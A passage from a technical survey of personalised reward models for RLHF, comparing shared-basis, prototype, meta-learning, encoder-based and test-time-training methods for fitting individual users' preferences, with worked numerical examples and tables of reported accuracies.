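$$\min_{V,\,\{w_u\}} \; \sum_{u} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_u|} \sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}_u} -\log \sigma\big(\Delta^{\top} V w_u\big), \qquad w_{u,k} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_{u,k} = 1$$

Here 𝒟ᵤ is the set of user u's comparisons. Averaging by user gives someone with ten comparisons as much influence on the basis as someone with 200. Pooling the comparisons would give the second person 20 times as much influence. Averaging by user is fairer to people who label little, but each of their noisy choices then counts for more.

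With only one column, the restriction on weights leaves 1 as the only permitted weight, so every user has the same reward and LoRe becomes an ordinary shared model. Signed weights can distinguish users even with one column. If v is a direction for longer answers, a weight of +1 describes a user who likes them and a weight of −1 describes a user who dislikes them.

LoRe needs a second column, −v, to represent both people. The weights (1, 0) describe the first user, (0, 1) the second, and (0.5, 0.5) someone who doesn't care about length. In synthetic data with opposed users, Eldagla and colleagues found that one signed column and two LoRe columns were equally accurate. They say the two can represent exactly the same rewards. That would be true if the weights only had to be non-negative, but LoRe's weights must also sum to one, so every user's vector lies between −v and v. LoRe can represent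 a stronger preference only if training makes the columns longer.

K + 1 columns with LoRe's non-negative weights can match K columns with signed weights, as long as there is a limit to how strong users' preferences can be. For example, if users vary along two directions with any combination of signs, three columns are enough, because a large enough triangle can enclose any bounded set of points on a plane. Requiring non-negative weights therefore matters most when the developer allows very few columns.

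*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of weights in a different model of taste. In one version, PAL-A, each user has an ideal point, and their reward for a response falls as its squared distance from that point grows. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed ideal points in 1950. They suit qualities that a user can find too low or too high, such as the length of an answer. A user whose ideal length is 200 words ranks a 200-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 400-word answer last. A reward proportional to length could only rank them from longest to shortest or the reverse.

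PAL-A learns K prototype points from everybody's comparisons, and each user's ideal point is a blend of the prototypes. A small network f maps the responses and the ideal points into a space where distance is supposed to match how people judge similarity. When f is a linear map A, the reward separates neatly. Let a = Pw be the user's ideal point, where the columns of P are the prototypes, and let M = AᵀA. Then

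$$-\lVert A(x - Pw)\rVert^2 = -x^{\top} M x + 2\,x^{\top} M P w - \text{a constant for each user}$$

In this formula, x is the embedding of the prompt and response together. The first term is the same for everybody. The second combines a shared basis, the columns of 2MP, using the user's weights w. The constant cancels when a user compares two responses. So a linear PAL-A is a shared reward plus a personal one, although the personal term also includes whatever the users' weights have in common.

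Here the average of several users' rewards is the reward of a user with their average ideal length, minus a constant. Suppose one user's ideal length is 200 words and another's is 350, and the reward is the negative squared distance from the ideal, measured in hundreds of words. Answers of 100, 200 and 400 words then have rewards of −1, 0 and −4 for the first user and −6.25, −2.25 and −0.25 for the second. The averages are −3.63, −1.13 and −2.13, which are the rewards of a user with an ideal length of 275 words, minus 0.56. Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of the training users as the starting point for a new user. In the linear case, this is the same as using the mean reward as the population baseline, but with a nonlinear f the two generally differ.

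The other version, PAL-B, lets the target depend on the prompt. Each of K prototype functions converts the prompt into a direction, the user's weights blend those directions, and the reward measures how well the response lines up with the blend. Bose and colleagues note that PAL-B is a special case of a shared basis in which the K scores have a particular form. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because PAL-A often takes more engineering work to perform as well.

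Chen and colleagues also prove a bound for linear PAL-A that helps explain why sharing saves data. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the excess loss on new pairs from the training users is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + KD + KN}{N m}}$$

for N users with m comparisons each. When N is at least about D², this shrinks to √(K/m), so the number of comparisons needed from each person depends on the number of prototypes and not on the size of the embedding. But for D = 4,096, D² is about 17 million users. The result shows how the cost of learning the shared part spreads over many people, but it doesn't guarantee good accuracy with the 1,000 or so users in a typical dataset.

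PAL and LoRe can only represent people who fall between the prototypes or basis rewards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't generalise to a new user outside that region. Signed weights remove this restriction, but they still can't represent a preference outside the span of the columns.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

None of the methods so far fits the population part and the personal part as separate quantities. Eldagla and colleagues do so in Reward Basis Decomposition. It keeps LoRe's frozen embedding and linear basis, allows weights of either sign, and writes each user's weights as wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ. The direction Vw̄ is the population baseline, and Vδᵤ is the user's deviation. Training minimises

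$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log\sigma\big(\Delta_i^{\top}V(\bar w+\delta_{u(i)})\big) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_\delta}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2$$

Here N is the number of users, n is the total number of comparisons, Δᵢ is the embedding difference for comparison i, and u(i) is the user who made it. The first term is the average Bradley–Terry loss over all n comparisons, so each user's weight is proportional to the number of comparisons they labelled. The other two terms are ridge penalties (penalties on squared size). λ_pop controls how far the population direction can move from zero, and λ_δ controls how far each user's direction can move from the population direction. Neither penalty pulls towards the pretrained reward head, whereas LoRe's released code has an optional penalty that pulls the basis towards it.

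The penalties are what separate the population from the person. Adding any vector to w̄ and subtracting it from every δᵤ leaves all the rewards unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't determine the split. If λ_δ were zero and λ_pop were positive, the cheapest solution would put everything into the deviations and leave a population direction of zero. With both penalties positive, setting the derivatives to zero gives a simple relationship at the minimum:

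$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} V\delta_u = \frac{\lambda_{\text{pop}}}{\lambda_\delta}\, V\bar w$$

Eldagla and colleagues chose λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10, so the average deviation is a thousandth of the population direction. The baseline is therefore almost exactly the unweighted average of the users' fitted directions, even though the loss gives more influence to users with more data.

The fitted directions aren't the users' true ones, however, because the penalty shrinks them. The two users with gaps of +4 and −1 show the effect. Suppose they have equally many comparisons, enough to reveal exactly how often each picks A, and take λ_pop = 0 and an embedding difference of length one:

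| λ_δ | Population gap | First user's fitted gap | Second user's fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.50 | 4.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.85 | −0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 1.46 | −0.24 |
| very large | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

With a weak penalty, the baseline is the mean reward, and with a strong one, it is the pooled fit. The shared part of the weights therefore depends on the penalties, so a study that uses it as a baseline should report them. The values in the table don't carry over to real data, because the strength of a given λ_δ depends on the size of the embedding differences.

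Averaging the loss also affects how much each user's data counts. A user with twice the average number of comparisons effectively has half the penalty, so their deviation can grow larger. But if every user's comparisons double, the balance between loss and penalty stays the same. A developer who collects more data from everyone should therefore retune λ_δ, or the model will keep shrinking the deviations as if data were still scarce.

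Training updates V, w̄ and every δᵤ together and stops when the validation loss levels off. The starting scale of V matters because each gap is a sum over 4,096 numbers. If V starts too large, the gaps are so large that σ is almost exactly 0 or 1, and training makes little progress. Eldagla and colleagues set the scale so that the initial gaps have a standard deviation of one.

Tuning took 33 runs, all with eight columns: four to compare learning rates, 25 to try every combination of five values for each of the two penalties, and four to check the learning rate again. Every run started from the same random numbers because different starting points changed validation accuracy by about three percentage points, while neighbouring penalty settings differed by only about a tenth of a point. If the starting points had varied, the best score would have reflected the starting point more than the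 penalties. Once the embeddings are saved, a fit with 200 users takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor.

### What the fit can and can't identify

The columns of a fitted basis with signed weights have no unique meaning, because a different basis can produce the same rewards. Suppose the columns stand for detail and warmth, and a user's weights on them are 3 and 1. Columns for "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth", with weights of 2 and 1, give the same reward: 2(detail + warmth) + 1(detail − warmth) = 3 × detail + 1 × warmth. No set of comparisons could therefore show which basis is right.

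The general proof takes one line. For any invertible K × K matrix R, replace V with VR and every weight vector w with R⁻¹w. Then

$$(VR)(R^{-1}w) = Vw$$

so every reward is unchanged. In Reward Basis Decomposition the penalties are unchanged too, because they depend only on Vw̄ and Vδᵤ. The data can identify these products, along with the space that the columns span, but not the columns themselves. Eldagla and colleagues therefore report only the population direction and the users' directions. When they want axes to interpret, they compute the main directions in which the users' deviations vary, which come out the same whichever basis training happened to find.

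This is also why the penalty applies to the length of Vδᵤ rather than δᵤ. A penalty on the weights alone, like PReF's, would give different values for two descriptions of the same user.

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, which rules out most of these changes of basis but generally not all of them. If every user is a blend, with nobody at a corner, a slightly larger triangle around the same users fits the data just as well but has different columns.

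The size of a user's weights also depends on how consistently they choose. In the Bradley–Terry model, a larger gap between two answers' scores means a more predictable choice, so someone who shares the population's tastes exactly but answers carelessly will have smaller weights on everything. If the population's gap for a pair is 1.0 and theirs is 0.4, the fitted deviation is −0.6, even though they prefer the same answer. Counting large deviations would therefore overstate how much people's tastes differ.

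### What each method stores and assumes

Shared-basis methods store only a handful of numbers per user. The method in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stores more because it changes the network itself. It adds a correction for each user to the parameter matrices of an initial reward model. The correction is the product of a matrix B, which all users share, and a smaller matrix Wᵤ specific to that user. If Wᵤ is zero, the user gets the initial reward model, so that model is the baseline. As with any pretrained baseline, a shift common to all users ends up in the personal matrices unless the developer subtracts the average of those matrices.

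A rank-8 correction to a layer with 4,096 inputs would need 32,768 numbers per user, compared with eight for Reward Basis Decomposition. On Reddit summaries, Liu and colleagues' method reached 74.65% accuracy with Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method they tested, which is a modest gain for so much more storage.

| Method | Shared by everybody | Stored for each user | Assumption about how people differ |
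|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | A 2-billion-parameter network with d outputs | d signed weights, 32 in the main comparisons | They weight the same learned features differently |
| PReF | A 0.5-billion-parameter network with 6 or 8 outputs | 6 or 8 signed weights | They weight a few base rewards differently |
| LoRe | A basis on frozen embeddings | One weight per column, summing to one | Each person is a blend of the basis rewards |
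| PAL-A | A small network and K prototype points | K weights summing to one | Each person has an ideal point among the prototypes |
| PAL-B | A small network and K prototype functions | K weights summing to one | Each person's target is a blend that depends on the prompt |
| Shared low-rank adaptation | An initial reward model and the matrix B | A matrix Wᵤ for each adapted layer | The network needs different changes for each person, along shared directions |
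| Reward Basis Decomposition | A basis on frozen embeddings and the weights w̄ | K signed deviations, 8 in the tuned version | People depart from a common reward, usually by a little |

The shared parts also differ in size. Bose and colleagues count the trainable parameters in LoRe as 4,096B + BN for B columns and N users, which is about 51,000 with ten columns and 1,000 users. By their count, PAL with ten prototypes needs about 2.4 million, nearly all of them in its small network. A linear basis takes less compute to fit and has less capacity to memorise the training comparisons, but it can use only what the frozen embedding already represents linearly.

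All of these methods give each user a single set of weights that applies to every topic. They can still represent someone who wants short answers about cooking and long ones about history if the shared part treats length in the two subjects as separate directions. This is possible in principle because the embedding covers both the prompt and the response. But these separate directions use up columns quickly, and a basis with eight columns has little room for tastes that vary by subject.

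## Adapting to a new user from a few comparisons

Developers train the network, the reward basis and the population weights before a new user arrives. They then freeze all three and fit only the user's deviation, which is a few numbers. The deviation starts at zero, so the model's initial predictions for the user are the same as the population's.

### Fitting only the deviation

The procedure has four steps:

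1. Compute the embedding difference Δ for each comparison, as in training.
2. Multiply by the frozen basis to get z = VᵀΔ, which lists how much higher the chosen response scores on each reward direction.
3. Set the user's deviation δ to zero.
4. Adjust δ to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log\sigma\big(z_i^{\top}(\bar w+\delta)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

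The population's contribution to the gap, zᵢ·w̄, is fixed for each comparison, so this is logistic regression with a known offset. Any standard solver will find the minimum.

Suppose there is one reward direction and the population's weight on it is 1. A new user makes five comparisons, and in each one the population's favourite scores 1 higher than the alternative. The population would pick the favourite 73% of the time, but this user picks it once. The loss is −log σ(1 + δ) − 4 log σ(−1 − δ) + (λ/2)δ², which is smallest where 5σ(1 + δ) − 1 + λδ = 0.

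| λ | Deviation | User's gap | Predicted chance of picking the population's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.39 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 1 | −1.22 | −0.22 | 44% |
| 10 | −0.24 | +0.76 | 68% |
| infinite | 0 | +1.00 | 73% |

With no penalty, the model predicts one in five, matching the user's record. At λ = 1, the predicted preference is still the reverse of the population's, but only barely. The crossover is at λ = 1.5, and at λ = 10 the user still gets the population's favourite.

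It can be reasonable to overrule a user who has disagreed four times out of five, because that user may still be average. An average user, who picks the favourite 73% of the time, would pick it at most once in five comparisons about 2% of the time. Among a million average users, roughly 20,000 would look like contrarians by chance. For a user who rejects the favourite all five times, the unpenalised fit gives a deviation of minus infinity, while the fit with λ = 1 gives −1.68.

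The penalty has less effect as the number of comparisons grows. If the user keeps choosing in the same one-to-four ratio, the preference flips once λ is less than 0.3 times the number of comparisons. At λ = 10, that takes about 35 comparisons. Fifty comparisons at λ = 10 give the same deviation, −1.22, as five at λ = 1.

### Choosing the penalty

If users' deviations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ, minimising this loss gives the most probable deviation for the user. λ = 1 therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of 1, and λ = 10 to about 0.32. In the example, a user needs a deviation below −1 to prefer the other answer. About 16% of users would have one if λ = 1, but fewer than one in 1,000 would if λ = 10, and five choices are too little evidence to outweigh odds that low.

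The right λ therefore depends on how much people actually differ. Computing the variance of the training users' fitted deviations is a tempting shortcut, but noise inflates those deviations and the training penalty shrinks them. It's safer to rehearse the arrival of new users:

1. Leave some users out when training the basis.
2. Reveal only as many of their comparisons as a real newcomer would supply.
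3. Fit each user's deviation with several values of λ, for example from 0.1 to 100.
4. Keep the value with the lowest average loss on those users' remaining comparisons.

The candidates should include an infinite λ, which means no adaptation. If that value performs best, this amount of data doesn't justify a personal score. Code that averages the loss over comparisons, instead of summing it as above, has to divide λ by the number of comparisons to get the same behaviour.

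It also matters what the penalty pulls towards. PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, pulls a user's weights towards zero rather than towards the population. The printed formula adds the penalty to a likelihood that the method maximises, which would reward large weights. The sign is presumably a mistake. In the example, a pull towards zero with λ = 10 gives a weight of −0.13. The five choices override the population's view despite the heavy penalty, because the fit doesn't include that view.

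*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports that, on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, PReF ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new users. A shared reward with no personal part scored 90.5% on the new users. PReF may have done worse because it had to relearn the preferences everybody shares from each new user's few comparisons.

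### Reward-feature models with one to 50 comparisons

The same problem appears in simulations by Barreto and colleagues when there is very little data. Their reward-feature model fits a new user's weights from scratch, and after a single comparison it was 55% accurate, compared with 62.6% for the shared model. A deviation with a suitable penalty would have started near the shared model's accuracy.

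Fitting more parameters made the results even worse. Another version learned a small neural network along with the user's weights. With three hidden layers, it reached 55% from ten comparisons and 57% from 100, both below the shared model.

The simulated users were unusually easy to learn from because they always chose the response with the higher reward. Real people choose less consistently, so learning their preferences will probably take more than the 30 comparisons that were enough in simulation. A somewhat harder test used existing reward models as the users and held out one at a time as the new user. With 50 comparisons, the reward-feature model matched or beat the shared model in most cases.

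### Asking informative questions

A user who answers ten questions about the same trait reveals little about any other. PReF therefore picks each question according to what the earlier answers have left uncertain. It begins with a random pair. After each answer, it refits the user's weights and computes a matrix that records how much it knows in each direction:

$$H = \sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^{\top} + \beta I, \qquad \text{uncertainty}(z) = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}$$

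Here zₛ is the difference in base rewards between the two responses in question s, pₛ is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first, and β is the weight of the penalty. PReF then uses the candidate pair with the highest uncertainty as the next question.

Suppose the base rewards are detail and warmth, and a user has answered four questions whose responses differed by 1 in detail and not at all in warmth. If the model gave each response a 50% chance of being chosen, every answer adds 0.25 to the detail entry of H. With β = 0.1, the detail entry is now 1.1 and the warmth entry is still 0.1. The uncertainty is 0.95 for a new pair of responses that differ by 1 only in detail, and 3.16 for a pair that differ by 1 only in warmth, so the next question is about warmth.

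PReF can also create a question instead of searching for one. It finds the direction it has the least information about, then generates one response that scores high along that direction and one that scores low. This is justified by a proof that the user's true weights probably lie in a certain region around the estimate. The bound on the region's size grows exponentially with the number of base rewards, but this doesn't affect the choice of question because the size multiplies every candidate's uncertainty equally.

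The score zᵀH⁻¹z does not account for how predictable the user's answer to a candidate pair is. In logistic regression, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a pair predicted at 50% and about 0.05 for a pair predicted at 95%. Multiplying the score by this factor would steer the system away from pairs whose answers it can already predict.

Even without this refinement, 15 selected questions did as well as more than 40 random ones. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-4o simulating 84 users, each with two traits, such as liking concise and formal answers. A language model also judged the results. PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. In a separate test on simulated PRISM participants, ten comparisons gave an 80% win rate, compared with 62% for system prompts in which the real participants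 had described how they wanted a chatbot to behave.

### PReF's study with volunteers

In PReF's simulations, about ten answers were enough to personalise a model. The 67% win rate over default GPT-4o answers was measured separately, in its study of 28 volunteers.

The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. The algorithm chose the first 15 questions, which were used to fit their weights, and the last 15 were random questions used as a test. The volunteers didn't know about this split. The base rewards came from the simulated users, so the study tested whether traits learned from GPT-4o's role-play would carry over to people.

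The researchers couldn't retrain GPT-4o, so they had it write a short default answer and then revise that answer in many styles. They used the volunteer's fitted reward to pick one of the revisions, so only the personalised answers had been revised. Showing volunteers the revision picked using another person's weights would separate the effect of revising from that of the personal weights.

The confidence interval on the win rate is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give. This fits the spread between volunteers: some preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The paper suggests that its small set of traits didn't include anything the indifferent group cared about. (It's also unclear how many people the result covers, because an appendix gives the number of participants as 25.)

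### Learning where to start

A developer can look for the starting weights that adapt best to new users, instead of averaging the training users' weights. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Meta Reward Modeling. For each training user, the method takes one gradient step from the shared starting weights using 10% of the user's comparisons, then measures the loss on the other 90%. It uses this loss to improve both the starting weights and the base rewards. To adapt to a new user, it takes the same single step from the learned starting weights.

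Taking only one gradient step also shrinks the deviation. In the five-comparison example, the slope of the loss at the population weight is 5σ(1) − 1 = 2.66. A step of size 0.1 gives a deviation of −0.27, close to the result for λ = 10. A step of size 0.46 gives −1.22, the same as the result for λ = 1. A user with no comparisons keeps the starting weights.

Meta Reward Modeling also gives more influence to users whose preferences it predicts badly. It multiplies each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/0.5), where τ is roughly the median loss in the current batch. A user whose loss is 0.5 above τ gets a multiplier of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below gets 0.27.

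The tests used real people's choices. Half of the 1,287 PRISM users were new, with about three conversations available for adapting to each. The Reddit summaries data had only 40 annotators, and each of the 20 new ones supplied 50 comparisons.

| Accuracy for new users | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% |
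| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The results in the Reddit column come from training with 100 comparisons per user. The version with older embeddings is the fairer comparison, because most of the other methods used those embeddings too. It beats the shared reward by 0.7 and 1.2 points, while LoRe and PAL did worse than the shared reward on PRISM.

It's unclear how much of this small gain comes from adapting to the person. Cai and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.001 on PRISM. If the optimiser starts fresh for each user, its first step changes each of the two weights by about 0.001, however strongly the comparisons favour one direction. The base rewards could be large enough for such a step to matter, and accuracy did rise as new users supplied more comparisons. But some of the gain could also come from a better shared reward produced by the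 training procedure. Scoring the same users with the starting weights would show how much each contributed.

The extra emphasis on difficult users had little effect. Accuracy for the worst tenth of new users on PRISM was 37.9% with it and 37.2% without it. Both figures are below chance, partly because the worst users were chosen after the test, which also selects people with unlucky test sets.

### Reading the user's comparisons with an encoder

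Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts to a new user without further training. One network, the encoder, takes the user's comparisons and outputs a normal distribution over z, a list of numbers that describes the user. A second network, the decoder, takes a prompt, a response and z, and outputs a reward. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for how far each user's distribution is from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1).

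The encoder can avoid the penalty entirely by giving every user the standard curve. Then z is only noise, the decoder learns to ignore it, and every user gets the same reward. Researchers call this failure posterior collapse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found it in VPL on a benchmark with four simulated user types, who care about helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. The share of numbers in z whose mean varied noticeably between users was 0% at every penalty weight and with both language models they tested.

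Those penalty weights ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the pressure to collapse was very weak, which suggests the decoder was getting almost nothing useful from z. Kim and Kim offer two reasons: the encoder is poor at compressing noisy comparisons of long texts, and the decoder can already predict most choices from the prompt and response.

Their remedy starts from an imaginary opposite user, made by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison. In a healthy encoder, they noticed, the swap reverses the sign of the mean of z and leaves the variance alone. In a collapsed encoder it changes neither. So they add a loss that rewards the healthy pattern:

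$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

Here μ is the mean, ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, and η balances the two terms. The first term is 1 if the opposite users get identical means and 0 if their means are exact mirror images. Two other changes let the distribution of z take more complicated shapes and let the decoder rely less on z when the signal is weak. Together they add less than 2% to training time.

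With four types of user, this raised accuracy from 57.1% for a shared reward to 61.6% on a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 57.4% to 62.2% on an 8-billion-parameter one. With two types, the gains were only about one point. VPL itself hadn't collapsed in the two-type comparison, since around 90% of the numbers in z varied between users. It did no better than the shared reward, so avoiding collapse, though necessary for personalisation, evidently isn't enough.

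Collapse isn't inevitable either. In PReF's simulations, VPL achieved a 78% win rate after five comparisons, slightly ahead of PReF, though it stopped improving at 80%. Its published accuracy on the four-type benchmark, 61.5%, is also higher than its accuracy in Kim and Kim's runs. Barreto and colleagues got 61.6% on the same benchmark by using two to eight comparisons to fit weights on frozen reward features. Although the language models and protocols differed, their plain logistic regression reached about the same accuracy as the repaired encoder.

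### Keeping track of uncertainty

Variational reward factorisation (VRF) combines an encoder with a shared basis. The encoder turns each comparison into its own bell curve, and a simple formula merges them:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

Comparisons with a smaller variance count for more. If one comparison places the user at 1 with variance 1, and another places them at 3 with variance 4, the merged estimate is 1.4 with variance 0.8. VRF then measures how close the merged curve is to each base reward's shared curve. Closer curves get larger weights, and the user's reward is the weighted average of the base rewards, as in LoRe.

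VRF also moves its predictions closer to 50% when the base rewards disagree. Suppose a user weights two base rewards equally, and they give gaps of +3 and −1 for a pair. The average gap is 1, which would normally give a prediction of 73%. VRF divides this gap by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance between the base rewards' gaps. Here v is 4, so the prediction falls to 65%.

However, the merging formula does not account for how far apart the means are, so the variance σᵤ² shrinks with every comparison, and by as much when the comparisons contradict each other as when they agree. Inconsistency can show up only in the variance that the encoder assigns to each comparison, or in weights that spread over several base rewards.

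On PRISM, VRF ordered 61.6% of new users' pairs correctly, compared with 60.2% for a shared reward and 60.8% for PAL, the best earlier method in the few-comparison tests. Its lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when each user supplied a single comparison. VRF's predicted probabilities also differed less from actual frequencies on PRISM, by an average of 2.7 percentage points compared with 8.4 for the shared reward, although the difference was slightly larger for VRF in one of the two Reddit settings.

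Once the language model has processed a user's comparisons, VRF's encoder produces the user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while PAL, LoRe and PReF take 83 to 114 milliseconds to fit them. For a million users, that is 10 minutes compared with about 23 to 32 hours.

### Writing comparisons into the network

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, use test-time training, which means changing some of a network's parameters while it is in use. Their method, P-TTT, adapts one weight matrix in every sixth layer of the reward model. For each comparison, it reads the layer's internal activations at the end of the chosen response, k⁺, and at the end of the rejected one, k⁻, and makes one update:

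$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^{\top}$$

The vector v comes from the reward head and points in the direction that raises the reward. The update is a fixed formula, so P-TTT doesn't need backpropagation, the expensive step in ordinary training. In a simplified network with one adapted layer, the effect on a new response with activations k is

$$\text{change in reward} = c \sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-)\cdot k$$

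where c is a positive constant. A response gains reward if it resembles what the user chose and loses reward if it resembles what they rejected. If c is 1 and a response has a similarity of 0.9 to the one chosen text and 0.4 to the one rejected text, its reward rises by 0.5. The original matrix plays the part of the population baseline, and the update is the personal deviation.

All the updates to a layer share the same v, so the system could store each user as a single vector per adapted layer instead of a whole matrix. The drawback is that P-TTT adds a full-sized update for every comparison, so eight similar comparisons would produce twice the correction of four. In logistic regression, by contrast, a comparison stops changing the weights once the model predicts it confidently. Wang and colleagues tested P-TTT with four comparisons per user, and a user with 50 might need a smaller η.

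One experiment tested whether a model's predictions depend on which response the user chose. It reversed the labels on a user's past comparisons in ways that should reverse the answer to a new comparison. P-TTT changed its originally correct prediction 78% of the time, compared with 14% for a model that reads the same comparisons in its prompt.

P-TTT had the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 75.4% with two types of user, 64.0% with four types and 61.3% on PersonalLLM. The best competing methods scored 69.6%, 60.5% and 58.2%. But every type of user in the first two tests had appeared in training, so the model only had to identify which of the two or four known types a user belonged to. On PersonalLLM, 20 of the 120 test users were new, and the reported accuracy combines their results with those of the other 100.

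The same tests cast some doubt on swap-guided preference learning. With four types of user, it beat the shared reward by less than one point, compared with more than four points in Kim and Kim's experiments. The smaller language models could explain the difference.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the system computes for a new user | Comparisons per new user in tests | Work per user | With no comparisons |
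|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised deviation | One number per reward direction | Depends on λ | A small logistic regression | Population baseline |
| Reward-feature model | One weight per feature | 1 to 90 | A small logistic regression | No weights, so it needs a default |
| PReF | 6 or 8 weights | 5 to 40 | About 0.1 seconds | Predicts 50% for every pair |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 2 weights | About three conversations, or 50 comparisons | One gradient step | Learned starting weights |
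| VPL and swap-guided learning | A list of numbers, z | 2 to 20 for VPL | One pass through the encoder, 0.2 milliseconds for VPL | No estimate of z, so it needs a default |
| VRF | One weight per base reward | 1 to 9 on PRISM | 0.6 milliseconds | The merging formula divides by zero, so it needs a default |
| P-TTT | One update per adapted layer | 4 | One pass through the reward model | The reward model before any update |

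The times for PReF, VPL and VRF exclude the language model's processing of the comparisons, which all of these methods require. P-TTT took 0.08 to 0.15 seconds per test case, including this processing.

Accuracy figures from different papers don't show which method is best, because the papers built their test sets differently. A shared reward scored about 90% on PersonalLLM in VRF's tests and 49% in P-TTT's. In VRF's test, most pairs had an answer that nearly everyone preferred, so a method could do well with little information about the user. In P-TTT's, the shared reward did no better than chance, and only information about the user could improve accuracy.

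The gains are much smaller with real people than with simulated users. On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling beat a shared reward by 0.7 points for new users, and VRF beat it by 1.4. P-TTT's lead with two simulated types of user was 25 points. Eldagla and colleagues found that adaptation didn't beat the population direction on real data.

A penalised deviation and Meta Reward Modeling are safest for users who supply almost no comparisons, because both start from a usable shared reward and move away from it gradually. VRF did well from a single comparison, but a developer would have to add a default for users with none. The encoders' speed matters mainly when a company has to recompute millions of users at once. A person takes several seconds to compare two answers and won't notice whether the fit afterwards takes a tenth of a second or a thousandth.

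## Building a personal reward from a user's own writing

Many people have written years of emails, reviews or posts but have never compared two chatbot answers. Their texts come without rejected alternatives, so developers can't fit Bradley–Terry weights to them directly. Developers can instead tune a model on the user's writing. The implicit reward for a response is then the log-ratio of its probability under this personal model to its probability under a generic one.

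### A reward from two sets of probabilities

The justification comes from the last stage of RLHF, with its penalty for drifting from the starting point. Rafailov and colleagues used it in 2023 to derive direct preference optimisation (DPO), and Bu and colleagues apply it to individual users. If π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting point, or reference model, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

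The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate, and β sets the price of drifting. Three steps give the best π:

1. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one. Call the result π*.
2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

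3. Substitute this reward into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so π* is the optimum.

The second step is useful here because it lets anyone who has the trained model and the reference model recover the reward from their probabilities. The term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses.

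Suppose the reference model writes a long answer 80% of the time and a short one 20% of the time, the short answer's reward is higher by 1, and β = 1. Training raises the short answer's probability to 40.5%. The short answer's log-ratio is then log(0.405/0.2) = 0.70, and the long answer's is log(0.595/0.8) = −0.30. The difference is 1.0, the original reward gap. The trained model still writes the long answer more often than the short one because the reference model wrote it much more often.

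### What changes when the personal model is an adapter

This derivation assumes that reward training with a drift penalty produced the personal model. Bu and colleagues propose CoPe, which instead adds a small adapter to a frozen language model and trains the adapter to predict the user's texts word by word, with no reward or explicit penalty. They argue that the adapter still acts as a penalty because the original parameters stay fixed and the adapter's matrices have low rank.

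That argument is weak because low rank limits the directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far it can move along them. A small adapter with large enough weights can still change a model's output drastically. Short training at a low learning rate probably does more to keep the two models close.

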